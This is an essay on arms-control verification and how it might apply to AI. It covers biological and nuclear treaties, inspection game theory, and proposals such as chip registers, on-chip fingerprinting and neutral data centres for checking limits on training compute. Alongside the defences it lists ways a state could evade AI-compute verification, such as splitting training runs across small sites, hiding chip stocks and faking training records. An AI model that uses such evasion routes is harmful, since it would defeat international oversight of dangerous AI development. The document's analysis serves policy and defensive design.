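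The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, largely because the governments that wrote it did not think one was possible or worth a long fight. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and saw little military use for them, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections. A laboratory can also grow a dangerous microbe in the same equipment it uses for vaccines. Members can instead consult one another or complain to the Security Council, where five of them have a veto.

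The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Much better evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

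Inspections might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme sooner. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, although their hosts had tried to hide it. But the experts already knew from Pasechnik, a defector, where to go and what to ask. Russia later opened more civilian sites but never the military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

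Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification again. It had not agreed on any measures by the end of 2025, and the question remains open in 2026, ahead of a review conference due by 2027. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. An AI system could look for suspicious patterns in trade data or scientific papers, but it would not give inspectors access to closed laboratories.

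### Long-range nuclear weapons

New START, which came into force between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year on the numbers, types and locations of these weapons, and notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed one. Every missile had a unique identifier, so an inspector who found one in the wrong place could tell that the records were false.

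Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front end. A soft cover over the warheads let the inspectors count them without seeing their design. Suppose one side had secretly loaded extra warheads onto a tenth of its missiles, and each of the ten visits checked one missile at random. The chance of detecting the violation would have been 65 per cent in one year and 88 per cent over two. Inspectors might have missed a smaller violation for a while, but they would probably have found a large one fairly soon.

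The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would stay within the limits. The United States then stopped sending its own data and notifications. Each side could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections.

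In 2023, Baker judged the inspections under New START and two similar treaties a success because they coincided with only one accusation of serious secret cheating, the American charge that Russia had tested a missile banned under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He was measuring how well inspectors detect violations, not how long governments let them work. New START's inspectors are not known to have missed a large violation, but they lost their access because of a war that had nothing to do with the treaty. Inspectors of American and Chinese data centres could lose theirs because of a conflict over Taiwan.

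### When inspections put a state in danger

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation for the gaps in what inspections cover. Inspections open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to defeat the state that allows them.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The first state will keep an agreement only if

d[x + q(1 − x)]S ≥ dxG − k.

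Here x is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and q is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves both sides compared with an arms race or war, and G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one that gets caught. The cost of arming is k, and d is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose when the other side finds out, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With illustrative values of 0.9 for d, 0.2 for x, 1 for S and 0.09 for k, inspectors need a 62.5 per cent chance of detection in each period if G is 4. A more decisive weapon raises G, and if G is 5, they need 87.5 per cent.

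Closer inspection helps show whether a state is cheating, but it also reveals the state's defences, factories and other weapons. If this information improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race too much, that state will do better by using it than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse the inspections. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

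Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Most of the obstruction happened at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed spies among earlier inspectors, so he had good reason to think that full access could get him killed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have given inspectors full access and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, because inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces and found no active programmes, and the United States still invaded four months later.

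The argument better explains which weapons states have agreed to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it. Checking aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because its stocks of war material had fallen, in the Admiralty's words, to "a dangerously low level". A freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972, when satellites could check compliance. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases made up almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

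Careful design can reduce the danger. The United States began the INF negotiations by proposing inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead let each side watch the exits of one of the other's missile factories around the clock for 13 years. At the Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals resisted inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

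The danger that inspections will expose secrets is probably worse for AI than for missiles. Someone who sees a centrifuge during an inspection still has to build one, but a spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has the model itself. An attacker could also use a list of the main data centres to choose targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. The attackers may not have needed any information from the inspectors, since the locations of the main sites were well known. But Iran suspended cooperation afterwards, and for months the agency could not check what had happened to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Chinese officials considering an AI inspection agreement will know that inspections did not protect Iran from attack.

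Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help if it reported only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating. They would also have to trust it to keep out spies, which is hard after the CIA's activities in Iraq. Better remote sensing would help too, because it doesn't require access to sites. They also expect open societies to find arms control easier with each other than with closed ones. The United States publishes far more about its AI industry than China does, so it would gain more from inspections, while China would have more to fear from them, as the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

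### Why the kind of technology matters

In later work that produced the idea of a "dead zone", Vaynman and Volpe examined which technologies make this problem worst. They used two measures. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. They sorted 24 military technologies on these measures, some in more than one period, for 29 cases in all.

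| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States agreed on limits and could check them by satellite. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. States agreed on limits but avoided inspections or kept them narrow. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons. States often accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

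The table helps explain why states accepted IAEA inspections. The inspectors have to go inside enrichment plants, which can produce uranium for power stations or bombs, but they see little else there. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but not that they would find weaknesses in its armed forces.

In the 1960s it was fairly easy to tell scientific satellites from military ones, and neither had many uses. By the late 1970s this was harder, because armies and companies used satellites for many purposes and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviet side wanted the agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections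 thorough enough to check a ban could expose too much information.

Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone with a treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet programme and the American refusal of 2001 fit the theory well. But Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, and other explanations for why arms control failed are sometimes just as plausible. For example, few governments with strong drone programmes have wanted a treaty to limit them, whether or not compliance could be verified.

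Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. This is a reasonable inference about software, but it goes beyond their evidence because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons or serve as components, such as microprocessors, and much military AI is of this kind. A large data centre is also easier to find than a program, but it scores badly on the second measure because the same building may serve a bank, a hospital and an army.

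### What carries over to AI

Baker is more optimistic. He asks whether the objections that governments raised in nuclear negotiations would be any harder to overcome for rules on AI training that needs large numbers of specialised chips. He finds that the most important are secrecy, cost, and the lack of laws and precedents. On secrecy, he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same or less, including the disruption to their owners.

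His optimism depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and on governments starting a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. The study may still be right, but he did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, and the company's leaders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence a month after it appeared.

Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear agreement overcame one at least as bad, but an AI agreement might have to overcome all of these difficulties at once. The IAEA inspects civilian industry in many countries, but not the weapons of the great powers. New START covered those weapons, but not a fast-moving private industry with thousands of customers. Governments also accepted nuclear inspections after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and Baker concedes that they are likely to accept less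 inspection of AI until its dangers are as clear.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a newer paper, argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while nobody has a comparable way to tell in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that requires AI systems to be safe, but it matters less for the rules Baker considers, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

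AI inspectors could use many of the older inspectorates' methods, such as comparing declarations with records, choosing sites at random, arriving at short notice and sealing equipment between visits. Even false declarations can help inspectors, because a state that has to give details may contradict itself. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. Managed access would let a company hide its customers' data while showing how many chips it has. Inspectors would need new technical training, but the IAEA and the OPCW already know how to recruit people from rival countries, keep them impartial and protect what they learn.

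The physical advantages of nuclear inspections mostly do not carry over to AI. Weapons-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, and it has few other uses, so an unexplained kilogram is suspicious in itself. A copy of a model costs almost nothing and fits on a few disks, and inspectors cannot account for a country's software by weight as they can for uranium. Secret training also leaves no residue like the particles that nuclear inspectors collect from surfaces. Chemical weapons inspectors can infer a purpose from a quantity, because nobody needs a tonne of nerve agent for research. That method is also limited for AI, because a model that can help with ordinary programming may also be able to help with a cyberattack, and no quantity separates the two purposes.

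Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. They are expensive and easy to count when new. A few factories make nearly all of them, so their production is easier to track than that of uranium, which many countries mine. But chips have countless legitimate uses and give off no radiation. An inspector who finds 10,000 of them learns much less than one who finds 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, because the inspector still has to find out what the chips had been used for.

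The history of nuclear inspections also suggests that an AI inspectorate would need time to develop. The IAEA inspected only research reactors at first and took decades to gain its present powers, with the largest increase coming after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Baker advises governments to start small and leave room for stronger rules, which is good advice if they can survive the first serious failure and learn from it, as they did with Iraq.

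## How limits on AI development could be defined and checked

A limit on AI development is only useful if inspectors can measure what it limits. Developers can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, so most proposals limit computing power instead. Advanced chips cost around $30,000 each, and a large training run uses thousands of them for months. Inspectors could also measure electricity, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favors counting chips because electricity has so many other uses.

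Besides ASML, chip production depends on a few other firms, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.

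Governments could limit the total number of operations in a training run or the speed of the computers used for it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set numerical limits. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, another proposal sets the limit at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27. Both of the 10^27 proposals also cap computing speed, one of them at 10^19 operations a second, which is about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. At realistic efficiency, a computer of that size would take almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, so the speed cap would constrain a large run long before the cap on total operations did. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, but *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that exceeding it only gives a developer extra duties.

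### How big a prohibited training run would be

Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a training run of 10^25 operations needs about 2,900 chips to finish in that time. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run needs about 4 megawatts (MW). A run of 10^27 operations over the same period needs about 290,000 chips and 400 MW.

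The table shows roughly what outsiders could see if the run took place at one site and nobody tried to hide it.

| Operations | Chips for 100 days | Power | Satellites | Power records | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | No | Hard to tell from an ordinary business | Easy to miss |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably not | A lead, but with many false alarms | Might show the owner |
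| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | Yes | Yes | Probably show the owner |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | Yes | Yes | Very likely show the owner |

A patient developer is harder to see. Over a full year, a run of 10^25 needs only about 800 chips and 1.1 MW.

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site that draws 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW the equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

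Inspectors could use power records to find data centres because data centres, unlike most businesses, use the same amount of electricity day and night. A 2023 estimate, which probably misses some, puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at only 335 to 1,325 worldwide, so inspectors could check each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and cryptocurrency mines could be mistaken for them because their demand is similarly steady. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and its records might not show a site with its own generators.

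Chip sales data is more useful for identifying who owns chips than for finding where they are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located only about 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the number without a known owner to around a million. If those chips were as fast as H100s and one party controlled them all, which is very unlikely, it could carry out three training runs of 10^27 operations at once.

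A cheater could also divide a training run among many sites. If a run of 10^27 operations were spread over 100 buildings, each building would need about 4 MW, which is below the level detectable in the satellite study. Training across distant sites has usually been less efficient, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a precaution that little efficiency will be lost. The cheater would still have to obtain 290,000 chips, so tracking chips is a better defence against this method than searching for buildings.

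### How a fixed limit erodes

If developers make training three times as efficient each year, a capability that first took 10^25 operations to train takes about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. At sixfold a year, it takes about 4.6 × 10^22. Even if chips did not improve, a developer could complete that training in 100 days with about 107 chips at the threefold rate or 13 at the sixfold rate. Thirteen chips fit in two servers and would not have to be registered under the MIRI draft.

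Researchers disagree about the rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the halving time of about eight months mentioned earlier, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It also uses an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models with earlier ones that needed more training computation to perform equally well. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements that developers made after the main stage of training.

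| Estimate | Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years for what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times (range 1.8 to 6.3) | 5 × 10^23 (range 4 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24) |
| Price of running models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times (range 1.5 to 6.8) | 3 × 10^23 (range 3 × 10^22 to 2.7 × 10^24) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 10^22 at the middle estimate |
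| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 5 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^21 |

The two lowest estimates are close, although one concerns training and the other the cost of running a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, but it cites what appears to be the same 2024 study, so its range is probably not separate evidence.

The higher figures are less reliable. *Rosetta Stone* calls its own direct comparison "quite unreliable" because it covers so few models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score might fall 16 to 26 times a year but thought this overstated algorithmic progress. The low estimate from Ho and colleagues, however, covers only the period up to 2023 and leaves out later stages of training, where developers have since made much of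 their progress. Threefold to sixfold a year is a reasonable basis for planning, but a treaty should allow for a much faster rate.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data, in which case a ban on research into more efficient algorithms would not prevent most of the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For runs of 10^16 operations, they may have been only about twentyfold over ten years, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues' results imply. That finding is little help to inspectors, because the ceiling in the MIRI draft is a hundred million times larger than those runs.

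Satellites can help enforce a limit only for a time, because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, can perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If a treaty prohibited what 10^27 operations can achieve today, a site of that size could achieve it in about three years if the computation needed fell threefold a year, in less than two years if it fell sixfold, and in a year and a half if it fell tenfold. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more organisations.

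Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit can keep a capability out of reach forever. In their view, inspections can ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or experiments that need a lot of computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check limits on research, but warns that such work could also guide people trying to evade them.

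### Compute spent when a model is used

Limits on training also miss inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. A developer can stay below a training limit and often get better answers by letting the model work much longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* compares existing rules based on training compute and finds that none of them places any duty on inference. It cites three other ways to build a frontier model with a training run below the limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an already trained model.

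A cap on computing speed covers inference as well as training, because it applies whatever the chips are doing. But it would also limit how many customers a company could serve, so companies would resist it more than a cap on training.

### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs that later studies build on. It has four steps:

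1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only that data could produce.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the fingerprints. The company must then produce a transcript that explains each one.
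4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips to choose from.

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip, because a single fingerprint from a prohibited run is enough to expose it. When a run uses a small share of the owner's chips, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect each year is approximately

365 × ln(1/(1 − p)) × C/(qD).

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, C is the number of chips the owner has, D is the number of days the run would take on one chip, and q is the chance that a chip in the run recorded a fingerprint during the period under review. With a fingerprint every ten days on average and a 30-day review period, q is 0.95. A run of about 10^25 operations takes D = 115,000 days on an H100 at full speed. At a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 770 a year to have a 90 per cent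 chance of catching it. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would have to check about 24,000 a year.

Shavit assumed a world total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10^25 operations would then take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each could do 1,000. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But if training became three times as efficient each year for three years, inspectors would need to catch runs as small as 3.7 × 10^23 operations, which would take more than 6,000 inspectors. Such progress would also make sites harder to find.

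The design can also catch a cheater too late, because it is meant to discover a training run within 30 days after it ends, when the cheater already has the model and can copy it. The figures above also cover only runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the run later crossed the limit. Shavit proposes addressing both problems by looking for smaller runs and sampling continuously, which means more inspections.

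### The main methods compared

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into four claims to confirm:

- Companies used their declared chips as they said.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- Known data centres do no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rules.

A cheater will lie about whatever is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a careful cheater will hide a site and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught. That is less than half the 62.5 per cent that Coe and Vaynman's condition required in the previous section's example.

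| Method | Readiness | What the other side could learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Could start soon for new chips; slow for old ones | Who owns chips, and where they are | Chips sold before the register began |
| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors can count chips now | The layout and size of a site | Military sites, and what the chips were doing |
| Monitoring on the chip | Some features exist but are not secure enough | Ideally only whether the owner complied | Tampering, and older chips |
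| Network and power monitoring | Months to years | The same, unless the device has a hidden function | Small runs within the margin of error |
| Checks of declared runs | Still research | The same, if the checking computer is secure | Faked records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready now | Anything employees reveal | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Ready now | Which sources an accuser has, if it shows its evidence | Evidence that others may not accept |

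### Finding and counting the chips

Under a chip register, manufacturers would give each chip a hard-to-fake identity and record its movements until its destruction. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would keep working as limits fell, because it follows individual chips regardless of how many a cheater needs. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories involved. This would require China to open its chip factories to inspectors, since Huawei also designs AI chips.

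Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Shavit expected them to matter less as faster chips replaced them. But better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so a hidden stock could stay dangerous for longer than expected from the hardware alone.

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count chips, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install cameras and seals. Shavit suggests that an owner who did not want inspectors inside could remove the storage from a server and send it to a neutral site for examination. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. This would work, but it would also cut off every lawful customer who relied on the chips.

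Armed forces would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out of their data centres. Harack and colleagues recommend that states avoid putting AI facilities next to other sensitive equipment. They also want research on data centres built into containers, which an army could move to a secret location after inspection. They think inspectors could check very little about AI inside weapons today, and that the possibilities would still be limited after five years of serious effort. An agreement on frontier training is easier to verify than the rules on autonomous weapons that governments are discussing in Geneva, if those rules are meant to control how each weapon behaves.

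### Finding out what the chips did

Chips could provide evidence of how they are used. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. With stronger features, a chip could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model, without inspectors having to see either.

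Security features on a chip are hard to protect because the owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Chips that turn out to be insecure may be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues expect new security features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips, and the other side would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden anything in the chips.

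Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them and add them to existing equipment. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and a power sensor shows whether the chips are working harder than the declared jobs require. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. That seems optimistic, given that Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a device for every chip, or millions in total, and that the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chip.

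*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world instead. One connection is easier to monitor than thousands of chips, but the method isn't designed to detect undeclared chips. Equipment can also leak secrets through side channels, such as changes in its power use. In May 2026 MIRI published a survey of data-centre side channels and of defences that operators could add to existing data centres.

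Inspectors then have to check that the company's account of a training run is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so trusted computers would repeat random segments and compare the results with the company's records. Different hardware can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match, and a company might be able to construct false records that pass. Researchers have tests for some kinds of false records but no complete defence.

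These checks could take place in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The company would first hand over hashes of its data, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents. It would later send the data itself in encrypted form, and the neutral computers would confirm that it matched and run the inspectors' tests. The company would control what information left the building, and the inspectors would look after the machines. If only a pass or fail result left the building, inspectors would learn little beyond whether the company complied. Coe and Vaynman found that an agreement is always possible under that condition. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. No two rival governments have yet built such a data centre.

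### Employees and spies

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors could interview contributors regularly and in person, with questions limited to the agreement, and offer rewards and anonymity to anyone who reported a violation. These measures need no new technology, so governments could start them immediately.

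Nobody knows how well they would work. A government could restrict the secret work to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. Fewer people may also need to know about the work as AI takes over more of the engineering, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's permission, so they are the best hope of finding undeclared sites. A country with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to look. But other countries could find it hard to judge an accusation if the accuser would not reveal how it got its information.

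Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheater would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. In practice, one precaution can defeat several methods. A small team using old chips at a secret site could avoid the register, the inspectors and most potential whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues offer a plausible counter to every method of cheating they identified, but they admit that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or lack serious testing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already called for exercises in which experts try to cheat the verification system. Harack and colleagues judge that inspectors could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The IAEA, which already had inspectors, took roughly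 as long to expand its powers after Iraq.

### Whether an existing inspectorate could do the work

An existing inspectorate could count chips and maintain cameras and seals if governments gave it authority over AI. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the IAEA's tools for lessons about AI. Baker and colleagues adapted their four claims from an IAEA framework.

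An inspectorate would need many new staff to find out what the chips did, because deciding whether a company faked its training records takes specialists in machine learning, cryptography and chip security. AI inspections are likely to fail first at finding hidden chips, and the IAEA would not be much help there either, because it relies on national intelligence to find secret sites.

Inspectors would have still more work if they had to judge safety as well as count chips. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as independent confirmation of how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly. Government AI safety institutes have more relevant experience with these questions than any disarmament body.

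A joint US-Chinese commission, like the US-Soviet one set up for missiles in 1972, could hire former nuclear inspectors and copy their procedures. Other governments might prefer a neutral agency, because they would have little reason to trust a report that two rivals had negotiated.

A government can start using verification methods before there is a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many of these methods can also enforce domestic rules. A government that registered chips and tested power sensors at home would learn which methods work and have trained staff and equipment ready if a rival later agreed to a limit.

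## What keeps states inside an agreement, and what happens when one cheats

Inspections deter cheating only if other states act on what the inspectors find. Members also need reasons to stay when nobody is cheating, because a government can usually leave a treaty legally after giving notice. Existing arms control institutions have used rewards and penalties, and rewards have worked better.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

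Most NPT members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, of good-faith negotiations on disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes these as parts of a single deal, in which each group of states makes concessions because the other does.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have mostly kept the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Of the nine that exist today, five are recognised by the treaty, three (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined it, and North Korea left. The treaty probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

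Disarmament has gone less well. The world had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), down from about 70,000 in 1986. Most of that fall came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which, New START, has expired. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and BASIC lists China, India, Pakistan and North Korea among those expanding them.

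The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years. On 22 May 2026 their conference in New York became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted anonymously in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

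The five recognised nuclear powers had already weakened the rest of the text by forcing out language that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the final draft also lacked an earlier reference to human control over nuclear weapons. Yet the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that principle in Lima 18 months before.

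Only one state has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 56 years. If the promise of disarmament were the main thing keeping members in, more would probably have left by now. Most seem to stay because they don't want their neighbours to have the bomb, which is the logic of the assurance game. A similar AI agreement could hold for a long time among countries that are not trying to lead. But it would be a mistake to expect the same patience from a serious competitor that gave up its chance to lead in exchange for the leader's promise to slow down later.

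### What states could offer in return for limits on AI

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, modeled his proposal in *Chips for Peace* (2024) on the nuclear bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that accept similar rules, and keep advanced chips from those that refuse. The rewards differ mainly in whether the giver can withdraw them.

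| Reward | If the recipient cheats | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The supplier can stop deliveries, but chips already delivered keep working | The recipient could use them for a prohibited training run |
| Rented computing power | The supplier can cut it off within hours | The recipient depends on a foreign company |
| Use of models over the internet | The supplier can cut it off within hours | A supplier could also cut it off in an unrelated dispute |
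| Copies of models | Nobody can take them back | The recipient can train them further and remove safeguards |
| A share of profits | Payments can stop | The profits must exist first, and governments must agree to share them |

Nuclear history shows the danger of rewards that the giver can't recover. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

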